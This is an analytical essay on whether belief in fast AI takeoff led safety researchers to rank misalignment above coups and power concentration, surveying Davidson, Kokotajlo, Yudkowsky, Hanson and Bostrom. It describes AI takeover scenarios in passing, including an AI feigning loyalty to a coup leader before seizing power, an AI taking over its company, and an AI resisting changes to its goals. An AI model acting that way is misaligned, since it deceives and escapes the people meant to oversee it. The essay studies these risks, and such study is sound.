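They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, so they leave q open in the calculation above. Their argument shows how a coup could become possible, which is a good reason to take precautions, but it can't establish that coups are a larger danger than misalignment.

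### Would misalignment come first?

Davidson and colleagues argue that there is a risk of a coup whether or not alignment succeeds. They are replying to the argument that people have to solve misalignment before they need to worry about an AI's owner, since an AI that can seize a country for its owner can presumably seize it for itself. If alignment succeeds, a leader can align AI to one person instead of to the public. If it fails and nobody notices, a leader may attempt a coup with AI that is only pretending to be loyal, and the coup might succeed until the AI took power from the leader. Only an obviously misaligned AI would be likely to deter plotters.

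The objection is right that misalignment decides the final outcome when the AI is disloyal. But the AI gets its opportunity because someone put it in charge of the weapons. A rule that prevented any one person from commanding so many autonomous weapons might stop both the leader and the AI.

The LessWrong post that announced the report, *AI-enabled coups*, describes the risk as comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. It adds that the case for working on coups would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One commenter thought this assumption led to the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the future's value and a human takeover 10 percent of it. If a human takeover also ended the race that makes AI takeover likely, it would be an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10 percent.

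Another participant replied that if an AI seizes a country and hands it to the coup's leader, alignment is probably going well. Successful human coups would therefore happen mostly in worlds where an AI takeover was already unlikely. For example, the chance of AI takeover might be 30 percent overall but only 5 percent in the worlds where a coup leader could stay in charge. In those worlds, a coup would reduce the future's value by 10 percent to avoid an expected loss of 5 percent from AI takeover.

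The discussion then turned to whether the AI's obedience would be such good evidence. A misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place while that was useful, for instance in dealing with other countries, and take over later. It would be hard to say whether this was a human or an AI takeover.

For some precautions, the order of priority matters little. An audit that looks for hidden goals in an AI system could find either misalignment or a secret loyalty. The order matters more when deciding whether to merge the leading AI projects. A single project would face less competition and could invest more in safety and protect its models better, which might reduce the risk from misalignment. But there might be no outsiders with the expertise to check its systems, and the government would depend on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues recommend against centralising AI development unless it is necessary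 to reduce other risks.

### A decisive lead without a fast takeoff

People who stopped expecting a fast takeoff would still have reason to worry about a single winner if one group could gain a decisive advantage during a slower one. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that this could happen, and put the chance at 30 percent or more. He later restated and corrected the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage").

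Kokotajlo imagines a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but happens 10 to 100 times as fast. He thinks a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to take over the world during and after the real Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion, four months to three years would be enough during the takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so a project would only have to keep one for a few years.

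No country managed this during the Industrial Revolution because, Kokotajlo argued, spies and competitors had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy. An AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation, and would need to do so only for months or years.

He later found a mistake in the claim that a project could keep its lead. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The company is a year ahead. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can close the gap in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company now needs 1,000 ideas its rival lacks.

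A company that made all its own discoveries could keep up with the leader, because its progress would accelerate too. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, most of the acceleration helps both companies equally, and the lead in time shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concluded, "My original argument was wrong".

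The correction seriously weakens the argument but may not refute it. When a reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, Kokotajlo answered that it might. In his example, the lead in ideas still grows slightly. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

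Christiano had raised a different objection to the original argument, building on his 2014 point about selling inventions. He argued that a secretive company would still have to trade for equipment and other companies' private technology, so in a rapidly growing economy it would fall behind companies that sold what they invented. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

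Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. He usually imagined that AI systems had already taken over the company, so his main worry was still misalignment, even though he assumed a continuous takeoff. If the company's AI obeyed its owners, the same events would be a case of power concentration.

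### Where different authors stand

Both orders of priority are compatible with either kind of takeoff, as these examples show:

| | Misalignment first | Structure or power first |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Bostrom (2014) considered controlling the AI exceptionally difficult. Yudkowsky puts the risk of extinction above 95 percent. | Aschenbrenner (2024) thought a lead of months could be decisive and wanted democracies to win. Davidson and colleagues call preventing coups "a top priority". |
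| **Slower or continuous takeoff** | Kokotajlo (2019) imagined AI taking over the company that built it. Shah and colleagues (2025) assume approximate continuity and set structural risks aside. | Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) show how AI could make war more likely while working as designed. Drago and Laine fear that automation will cost citizens their political influence. |

Some of these placements are approximate. Davidson and colleagues treat very fast progress as a substantial possibility and do not say that coups matter more than misalignment. Shah and colleagues allow that continuous progress could also be very fast. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's submarine example does not depend on a particular takeoff speed.

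*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* discusses Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine under the replacement doctrine, whose supporters typically expect slower progress. Drago and Laine compare a highly automated economy to a state that depends on oil revenue. A government that gets its wealth from AI has less reason to educate its people or respect their freedoms, because it no longer needs their work. This could happen gradually and without a single winner.

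The table classifies works, and one person's works can belong in different places. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) start from the prospect of superintelligence and work out what long-term AI policy should take into account. They wrote the first version in 2016, only two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Aschenbrenner and Davidson's group show that someone can expect a fast takeoff without putting misalignment first. Aschenbrenner wants the right side to win, whereas Davidson and colleagues want to prevent any small group from gaining that much power. But they wrote in 2024 and 2025, after most of the period in question. If nearly everyone in the field had earlier assumed that control of AI would fail, belief in a fast takeoff could still have led them to put misalignment first. That assumption would then be as much a part of the explanation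 as the belief in a fast takeoff.

Kokotajlo and Shah's group show that one can put misalignment first without assuming a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument keeps the original argument's single winner, so it is compatible with the idea that belief in a decisive advantage set the priority and that a fast takeoff was only one way to gain that advantage. Shah and colleagues put misalignment first because structural risks are harder for a developer to address, a reason that does not require a single winner.

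## What would show that takeoff beliefs caused the priority?

A researcher might expect a fast takeoff and work on misalignment, but have chosen the work for another reason. They might have enjoyed the mathematics or followed a friend into the field, and met the argument about takeoff later. The belief would then justify the priority without having caused it. Takeoff beliefs caused the priority only if researchers would have ranked the problems differently without them.

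Political scientists have the same difficulty showing that an idea changed a policy. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, says they need evidence that the decision-makers held the idea, that they applied it to the decision, and that their circumstances did not fully determine what they believed. The last is often the hardest to show. For example, members of the US Congress who oppose abortion often represent voters who oppose it too, so they may vote against it from conviction or to keep their seats. Similarly, an institute founded to study misalignment will tend to hire people who already think it urgent, so their beliefs and their salaries will both give them reason to prioritise it.

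### Four predictions

If belief in a fast takeoff caused the misalignment-first priority, four things should be true:

1. Early writers stated the belief and argued from it to the priority.
2. Researchers who gave up the belief changed their priorities afterwards.
3. At any one time, researchers who held the belief were more likely than others to put misalignment first.
4. When the belief regained support, priorities moved back.

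These predictions hold only if belief in a fast takeoff includes the expectation that a single winner will lose control of its AI. Someone who stopped expecting a sudden jump but still expected that outcome within a year would have no reason to change priorities.

Early writings are the easiest evidence to find, but people often give respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds. Jacobs therefore prefers private records to public ones. One study of the Vietnam War found that American officials in closed meetings repeatedly reasoned from the appeasement of Hitler and from the Korean War. For AI safety, the nearest equivalent would be drafts and messages between colleagues, which are better evidence than a fundraising appeal.

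What people failed to discuss can also be evidence. When German officials designed the first public pension scheme in 1889, they thought of it as insurance. Jacobs found no record of them asking whether a future government might take the money, although opponents of building up a fund could have used the point. Within 30 years, political misappropriation had wiped out the fund. If early AI safety writers never asked who would own the winning system, even where the question would have helped their case, that would suggest their beliefs about takeoff had directed their attention elsewhere. But this silence would be weak evidence if most of the record is missing, or if everyone knew the answer and saw no need to write it down.

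A researcher who changes their mind about takeoff provides a better test, because their training and personality stay much the same. If the belief caused the priority, the priority should change after the belief does. The delay is hard to predict, since someone with ten years' experience in one kind of research can't switch at once. Jacobs describes how British officials kept to Keynesian economics through the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and abandoned it only after repeated failures that the theory could not explain. Anyone testing the claim about takeoff should decide in advance how long a delay to allow, because otherwise they could treat any delay as consistent with the claim.

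People who never believed in a fast takeoff can't show whether giving up that belief changes someone's priorities. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) describes arguments by Christiano and Grace that don't assume a sudden jump but still treat alignment as the source of the danger. Those arguments are evidence about giving up the belief only if Christiano and Grace once held it.

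Andrew Bennett's study of Soviet and Russian military interventions, which Jacobs discusses, offers a model for comparing researchers. The army stood to gain money and influence from wars, but veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the strongest military opponents of the later war in Chechnya. They had the same institutional interests as other officers, so their experience in Afghanistan probably explains their opposition. A similar study of AI safety would compare researchers who have the same training and similar jobs but disagree about takeoff. It should use the probability each researcher gives to a fast takeoff, because even a 20 percent chance might be enough to set someone's priorities.

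The most demanding test would be a return of belief in a fast takeoff, since few other explanations predict that priorities would change and then change back. Even if the belief did cause the priority, the reversal might be incomplete. Jacobs recounts how the British Treasury's rigid career structure kept Keynesian economists out until the Second World War, and then kept them in place for decades. People who had built careers in AI policy might also stay there after their view of takeoff changed. New entrants and funders making new grants should respond sooner, because they have less to give up.

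### Changed minds and changed membership

A field's average opinion can move without anyone in the field changing their mind. In this invented example, a field starts with 100 researchers, all of whom stay, and 300 people join later:

| | Researchers | Rank structural risk first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original members, at the start | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Original members, later | 100 | 25 | 25% |
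| Newcomers | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| Whole field, later | 400 | 160 | 40% |

The share for the whole field rises by 30 points, from 10 to 40 percent. If nobody had joined, it would have risen to only 25 percent, so 15 points come from people changing their minds, or *within-person change*. The other 15 points come from newcomers, or *turnover*.

This split depends on the order of the calculation. If we instead assume that the newcomers joined but the original members kept their old views, 145 of the 400 researchers, or about 36 percent, would rank structural risk first. Counted this way, turnover accounts for about 26 points. Changed minds account for only about 4, because the original members are now a quarter of the field. Both calculations are correct, but the first better shows whether the original members changed their minds, and the second better shows how much those changes affected the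 enlarged field.

*Where does social change come from?* (Firebaugh, 1992), a standard source on separating individual change from turnover, examined American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both processes contributed substantially to the move away from traditional attitudes. Turnover contributed steadily, while individual change contributed erratically from one survey to the next.

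Firebaugh's method can separate individual change from turnover using surveys that question different people each time. *Contextualizing Trends in Television Viewing and Computer Use Among U.S. Children* applies it to screen time and explains the arithmetic. The contribution of individual change is the yearly change among people born at the same time, multiplied by the length of the study. The contribution of turnover is the difference associated with each later year of birth, multiplied by the shift in the average birth year. A study of a research field could use year of entry instead of year of birth. Suppose support for putting structural risk first rises by 1 point a year among people who entered together, and is 2 points higher for each later year of entry. If the average entry year moves forward by six years over a ten-year study, individual change would contribute 10 points and turnover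 12.

But surveys of this kind don't follow individuals, so they can't show individual change directly, as Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) warn in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*. If the people most committed to misalignment left the field, the average opinion of those who entered when they did would shift even if nobody had changed their mind. Following named researchers over time avoids this problem.

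The boundary of the field can move too. Someone replying to a summary of Adamczewski's essay pointed out that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that they may just be "inside the fence more than before". They would count as newcomers, although they might have held their view for longer than many insiders had held theirs.

Research on the general public gives some reason to expect turnover to matter. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* analyzed the same Americans' answers to 183 survey items between 2006 and 2014. The results somewhat favored the view that adults have settled dispositions over the view that they keep updating them. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compared 56 items across eight countries and found that opinions on sensitive subjects changed more through generational replacement. These findings are only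 a rough guide to AI safety, where people debate their subject professionally and can join the field at any age.

Separating insiders from newcomers helps show why the field's priorities changed. If many insiders changed their priorities, arguments were probably the cause. If insiders kept their priorities and newcomers brought different ones, the cause was probably the change in who worked in the field. Neither inference is certain, since an insider might follow the available funding and a newcomer might have joined because of an argument. But a rise in concern about structural risk would not support the second prediction if it came entirely from newcomers who had never expected a fast takeoff, because they had no such belief to give up.

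Counting opinions also doesn't show where an idea came from. In the invented example, an original member might have written the essay that attracted all 300 newcomers, and half the rise would still count as turnover. Or a newcomer might have written the essay that persuaded 15 original members. Who first wrote a multipolar or gradual account of disaster is therefore a separate question from who later accepted it.

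Outsiders sometimes bring in ideas that insiders have not pursued. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after eminent life scientists died early. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published markedly more, drew on different earlier work, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. If AI safety works similarly, people with different priorities may have published elsewhere first, and a search confined to the field's own forums would miss them.

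### Other explanations for the same pattern

People who believed in a fast takeoff might also have prioritized misalignment because something else led them to both. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that many disagreements about AI safety rest on intuitions about whether the world changes smoothly or in jumps. It suggests that these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from particular observations, and that single pieces of evidence rarely change them. The essay treats most reasoning about AI strategy as a consequence of these intuitions, which supports the claim that takeoff beliefs caused the priority. But the same way of thinking could also lead someone to expect a sudden takeoff and, separately, to enjoy problems about an ideal machine with a precisely defined goal.

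To tell these explanations apart, one could look for people who revised their takeoff forecast for a specific reason, such as a new estimate of how much computing power AI research needs. Their way of thinking would be much the same. If their priorities also changed, the belief probably had an effect of its own. If not, a common cause would be more likely. Such people may be rare if the essay is right that these intuitions seldom change.

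Causation could also run the other way, if people drawn to alignment then adopted the premise that made it important. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, noted that AI is unusually fun to talk about and warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest stays constant while its reasons change. Garfinkel considered such drift a possible sign of motivated reasoning. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists six arguments for working on AI safety, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the others, and gives the same warning.

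The essay also explains why it need not be suspicious that people give different reasons for the same concern. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have worried that someone would use them deliberately, or that they would go off by accident, start a much larger chain reaction than expected, or destabilise politics. A movement whose members disagreed about these dangers could still have been right to worry.

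The most direct evidence about reverse causation is whether early writers cared about alignment before they expected a fast takeoff. It would also help to know whether they accepted conclusions that didn't suit them. Jacobs gives the example of someone who benefits from a welfare programme and defends it on egalitarian grounds. One can test their sincerity by checking whether they also support redistribution that brings them nothing. Similarly, a researcher who sincerely expected a fast takeoff should have doubted the value of testing weak systems, even if they most enjoyed that work.

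The content of the research is another clue. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, proposes treating detailed features of an outcome as evidence about its cause. If belief in a fast takeoff shaped early alignment research, we would expect researchers to have concentrated on getting one very powerful system right without a trial run. That focus would suggest the belief had an influence but be far from proving it, because someone who liked abstract puzzles might have chosen the same problems.

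Finally, outside events could have changed both beliefs and priorities. As large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, succeeded, people could watch AI improve through a series of weaker versions and see several companies compete to sell similar products. A researcher might therefore have stopped expecting a sudden jump and started worrying about competition in the same year, without either change causing the other.

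If language models changed people's priorities by persuading them that takeoff would be gradual, the causal claim is still true. It fails if events changed those priorities directly. Researchers who saw the same events but still expected a fast takeoff can help separate these possibilities. If they turned to structural risk as much as everyone else did, a change in takeoff beliefs was probably not necessary for the shift. Researchers who stopped expecting a fast takeoff before language models became commercially important are also useful, because that commercial importance cannot explain any change in their priorities before then.

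These explanations can also apply to the same person at different times. Someone might have taken up alignment because they expected a fast takeoff, and stayed ten years later because they had become good at it and liked their colleagues. The belief would then have caused their original priority, even though abandoning the belief later didn't change what they worked on.

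## Did the early writers reason from fast takeoff to misalignment?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom wrote most of the texts from which the early field drew its arguments. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Bostrom published his catalogue of existential risks in 2002. If belief in a fast takeoff made misalignment the first priority, both should have stated that belief and used it to argue for the priority. Yudkowsky did so openly. Bostrom, however, had discussed a sudden takeover by a single AI for twelve years before he wrote a book that put misalignment first.

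### Yudkowsky's forecast came first

A *seed AI* is a program that improves its own code. *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, predicted that a seed AI would advance in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". It said improvement would be slow only when people intervened or added computing power. The writer, almost certainly Yudkowsky, did not say in this passage how many days or weeks the advance would take. A sceptic had asked what the forecast was based on, if not a comparison with other kinds of growth. The writer answered that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences to compare with, and that he had designed the program and was explaining how he thought it would work.

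Yudkowsky did not yet see misalignment as the great danger. In autobiographical essays ten years later, he recalled assuming in the 1990s that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. Someone who believes that and also expects a fast takeoff has reason to hurry, since a superintelligence could soon end disease and poverty. The Singularity Institute's original purpose was to speed up AI development.

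By 2001 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether a mind beyond the human level would be benevolent or hostile, and described a design for "Friendly" AI, his term for AI whose goals are good for people. Part of his case was that an AI's psychology would probably differ from ours. That claim would be just as true if the takeoff lasted a century.

Yudkowsky therefore believed in a fast takeoff before he prioritized misalignment, and the belief alone did not lead him to that priority. He had seen it as a reason to build AI quickly until he stopped assuming that intelligence brings good values. This order counts against one rival explanation, that people drawn to alignment adopted the forecast afterwards to justify their interest. The forecast may still have strengthened the priority, because a fast takeoff leaves little time to correct an AI whose goals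 are wrong.

Yudkowsky has recalled that he considered working on human intelligence enhancement at the start of his career, but chose AI mainly because he did not expect useful enhancements to arrive in time to affect self-improving AI. This was a judgement about how soon such AI would come, and someone who expected a slow takeoff could also make it.

### "The first AI must be Friendly"

Yudkowsky's fullest early argument about what takeoff implies for priorities is in a chapter he wrote in 2007 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the "dominant probability" and described a case in which a self-improving AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or less.

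Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the process dies out after an average of about 1,700 improvements (1/(1 − 0.9994)). At 1.0006, the expected total grows without limit. A slight gain in an AI's programming ability could therefore determine whether it levels off or far surpasses everyone else. He also pointed out that human abilities had leapt ahead of other animals' under roughly steady evolutionary pressure, and that an AI might suddenly gain hardware by taking over computers on the internet.

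He derived from this what he called a *first-mover effect*, in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to cross some threshold. For this to hold, that AI must be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to protect humanity from later hostile AIs if it is Friendly. A short lead can be enough. In one of his examples, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival, builds molecular nanotechnology six hours before the rival can, and uses those six hours to disable it.

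Yudkowsky then sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some fail if a single group defects, and he considered these unworkable. Others need a majority, such as most voters or most countries. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. If there is a first-mover effect, one group could in principle secure the future by building one Friendly AI. But it would have to succeed on the first try, and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He therefore concluded that "the first AI must be Friendly".

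Yudkowsky also considered what would follow if he was wrong about the jump. If no single AI could cause a catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones, researchers could copy one another's successes. Legislators could make them report their safety methods, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. He wrote that if no sharp jump came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly.

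This is unusually good evidence, because writers rarely explain what they would do if they didn't hold the belief behind their priorities. If Yudkowsky had not expected a jump, he would have cared more about laws and shared standards, but he would still have been trying to give AIs good goals. His belief in a jump therefore better explains his lack of interest in institutions than his interest in alignment.

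He had other reasons to expect little from institutions, none of which depend on how long a takeoff lasts. He thought that a political movement takes decades and a lot of luck, and that raising $100 million is vastly easier than changing global politics. He doubted that regulating supercomputers could prevent AI, because laptops eventually match older supercomputers and because computers, unlike enriched uranium, are everywhere.

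Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that jumps could be arbitrarily large. He thought large jumps were probable. He also thought the assumption was the cautious one, since a bridge built for trucks will carry cars but one built for cars may not carry trucks. And he liked that it discouraged people from proposing to build AI without really understanding it. In this third reason, a view about how to do AI research supports an assumption about takeoff, whereas the causal claim is that belief in a fast takeoff set the priorities of AI safety. By the second reason, preparing for a large jump is sensible even for someone who thinks one is unlikely.

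*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* contains much more argument about what would follow from a sharp jump in AI capability than about whether one will happen. In a forum discussion of the chapter, a reader looking for an explicit argument for the risk found little beyond the remark that AI is the hardest global risk to discuss and the opinion that sharp jumps are the most likely outcome.

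Five years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent a system becomes when it uses its existing intelligence to improve itself. He observed that hardly anyone had tried to treat the intelligence explosion formally, although the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the idea in 1965. By 2013 Yudkowsky had been working on the goals of AI for twelve years, and throughout that time his priority had rested on a judgement about takeoff without a worked-out model.

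His institute presented its mission in the same terms. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe caused by an intelligence explosion. This was a public description, but it agrees with what Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also discussed programmers who build an AI to bring about communism, libertarianism or some other favourite system. He treated this as an honest mistake, like that of the first communists, who expected their revolution to make people happy. He paid far less attention to builders who know that other people will suffer and go ahead anyway. This fits the idea that his expectations about AI had directed his attention away from human power. But someone who expected builders to lose control of their AI would also have paid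 little attention to such people, whatever they thought about takeoff speed.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow the whole economy by improving itself.

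Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help make better tools. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret. Eventually its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Sets of tools sometimes improve one another rapidly, but he thought no more than three such episodes in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

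The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart understood the century's most powerful invention earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. If that is also true of AI, a secretive project would cut itself off from most of the insights it needs to grow.

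Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. Human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. He attributed the difference mainly to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat better at making tools, but the team still had ordinary human brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept, and did not see why AIs would build on earlier wins any more than human teams with tools do.

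Because they disagreed about growth, they also disagreed about what to do. Hanson argued that the best competitor's lead shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when they buy inputs from one another, since the winner's gains then also benefit its suppliers. Farming and industry had produced much less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more. He argued that anyone who feared one competitor would dominate the next great innovation should promote the factors that keep competitors close together.

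Yudkowsky first complained that Hanson was using "friendly" to mean "not dominant". He said a mind more powerful than all others could still be Friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. After Hanson reworded the passage, Yudkowsky agreed that the listed factors affect how soon and how much people should worry about an AI's goals. He added that he focused mostly on recursivity and on advantages that build on themselves, while other people who thought about the subject often focused on breaking up monopolies or on binding agreements to share the proceeds.

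So both men accepted that an AI's goals matter more when one project can pull far ahead, and Yudkowsky connected his focus to his view of how that happens. He made this connection while arguing with a well-informed critic, which makes it more credible than a similar statement to supporters would be.

The exchange also shows that someone could accept the danger of a single winner and still work on structure, as Hanson did when he recommended making a single winner less likely. Yudkowsky had already given his reason for rejecting this approach in the 2008 chapter, where he wrote that whether a lone defector's AI can cause a global catastrophe is "not subject to human decision any more than the speed of light". His argument implies that policy could not remove the first-mover effect, while Hanson thought information leaks, shared standards and antitrust rules could reduce it.

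### Bostrom before 2014

In his 2002 catalogue, Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a rough ranking of possible causes of sudden extinction. The first three were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. His example of bad programming was a superintelligence that converts the solar system into a calculating machine to solve a mathematical problem people gave it.

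Sudden growth is more prominent in Bostrom's separate list of futures in which advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a small part of what it could have. In the first, someone copies a human mind into a computer, and the copy improves itself so abruptly that it becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly the same. The world may then reflect the wishes of one selfish individual. In the second, a superintelligence with faulty goals takes over. In a version of the third, the AI arises suddenly, takes over the world and does what its owners want. Bostrom thus reasoned from a sudden jump to the importance of the winner's values, whether that winner was a person, a machine or a machine's owners.

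His recommendations did not put misalignment first either. He wanted more research on existential risks in general, an international framework for reducing them, and readiness for pre-emptive military action as a last resort. He also suggested measures against asteroids, risky physics experiments, pandemics and arms races. He wrote that developing superintelligence early would be good, because it could help with the other risks and people would have to face its dangers eventually. Like Yudkowsky before 2001, he wanted AI to come sooner even though he could imagine a sudden takeover.

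The same catalogue includes a slow disaster that Bostrom called a "whimper", in which civilisation continues but gradually loses what we value. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people do. Those that spent resources on art, play or other activities with no economic return would grow more slowly than competitors that didn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that two groups start with equal resources, and that the group that spends nothing on such activities grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 9 percent. After 500 years the slower group has about 1 percent of the total, although nobody has attacked it.

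Bostrom feared that the slower group would die out unless property rights were perfectly secure, in which case it would keep what it had but become insignificant. A society could tax the more ruthless competitors to protect everyone else, but it would then lose ground to societies that didn't. He concluded that the only solution might be a singleton, which could set the rules for everyone.

This disaster does not require misaligned AI, and it can happen because there is no single winner. Bostrom considered it "a weighty concern" for long-term strategy, since choices in the near future might start a process that nobody could stop. Bostrom, one of the field's founders, was therefore worrying about competition and gradual loss in 2002, in the same paper where he described sudden takeovers.

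Bostrom's short essay on singletons, written in 2005 and published in 2006, is mostly about institutions, because expecting a single winner had led him to ask what kind of world order would be best. He argued that a good singleton could prevent arms races, extreme inequality, a wasteful race to colonise space and the evolutionary drift he had described in 2002. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because no neighbours could overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. He thought a singleton could form through a decisive technological lead, but also through a moral code that rewards its followers and spreads until it is universal. He gave no time scale for any of this, and did not argue that getting an AI's goals right should come before other work.

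### *Superintelligence* by the page

By 2014 Bostrom had put the pieces in a different order. The middle chapters of *Superintelligence* take up the speed of an intelligence explosion, then decisive strategic advantage, then how an AI might take over, what it would want, whether doom is the default outcome, and how to control it. These are nearly the steps of the argument for putting misalignment first. In the paperback edition, the 320 pages of the main text divide as follows:

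| Subject | Chapters | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, paths to superintelligence and its forms | 1–3 | 74 | 23% |
| Speed, decisive advantage and takeover | 4–6 | 52 | 16% |
| What an AI would want, and whether doom is the default | 7–8 | 28 | 9% |
| Controlling an AI and choosing its values | 9, 10, 12, 13 | 93 | 29% |
| Multipolar scenarios | 11 | 32 | 10% |
| Strategy and conclusion | 14–15 | 41 | 13% |

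It is partly a matter of judgement how much of the book depends on a decisive advantage. The chapters on decisive advantage, takeover and doom clearly do. So does most of the chapter on which values to give an AI, since people would have little need to agree on one set of values for all humanity if many AIs with different owners shared power. These four chapters take up 71 pages, or 22 percent of the text. The other three chapters on control and values would be useful for any very capable AI, but the need to succeed the first time comes from the single-winner scenario. Including them raises the total to 140 pages, or 44 percent. The chapter on what an AI would want depends much less on a decisive advantage, because an AI can want more resources or resist changes to its goals even in a world with many competitors.

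The multipolar chapter is one of the three longest in the book. Bostrom begins with economics, comparing human workers to horses after the arrival of the car and considering what would happen to wages, capital and population. He then discusses life in an economy run by machines, including whether maximally efficient work would be enjoyable and whether evolution could eliminate consciousness, which continues the argument from 2002. He spends the last ten pages or so, nearly a third of the chapter, on how a world that starts with many powers might still end up with one, through a second technological leap, economies of scale or a treaty.

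Bostrom spends about eleven pages of the strategy chapter on competition before the takeoff, discussing the dangers of a race and the benefits of collaboration. We would expect the book's balance of topics if belief in a decisive advantage had shaped its priorities, but also if Bostrom had found the control problem more interesting or thought it more neglected. Page counts can't tell us which explanation is right.

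Bostrom's earlier work suggests that putting misalignment first also required a more pessimistic view of what an AI would want or how hard it would be to control. In his 2002 catalogue, he described sudden takeovers by a single AI but did not put misalignment first, writing only that "we might make a mistake" with a superintelligence's goals. By 2014 he considered control exceptionally difficult. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a sudden takeover first, then became more pessimistic, and then made misalignment the priority.

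### Reasons that did not require a likely jump

Some of the early technical work would have made sense under a slower forecast. MIRI's online version of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains why an AI that rewrites itself needs unusually reliable goals. If the AI's plan for acting in the world fails, it can learn from the failure and try again. But it might have to make a million successive changes to its own code without a single catastrophic one. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, the chance that all of them would go well is about 37 percent. That chance is the same whether the changes take an afternoon or thirty years, although thirty years would give people more opportunities to step in.

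Other people prepared for a jump they did not expect. Christiano doubted that change would be abrupt, but wrote in a comment on Grace's 2014 reading guide that the scenario was still worth thinking about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* separates the question of whether a soft takeoff is more likely from the question of whether people could have more impact by preparing for a hard one. Someone could answer yes to both, and so work on a scenario they thought would probably not happen.

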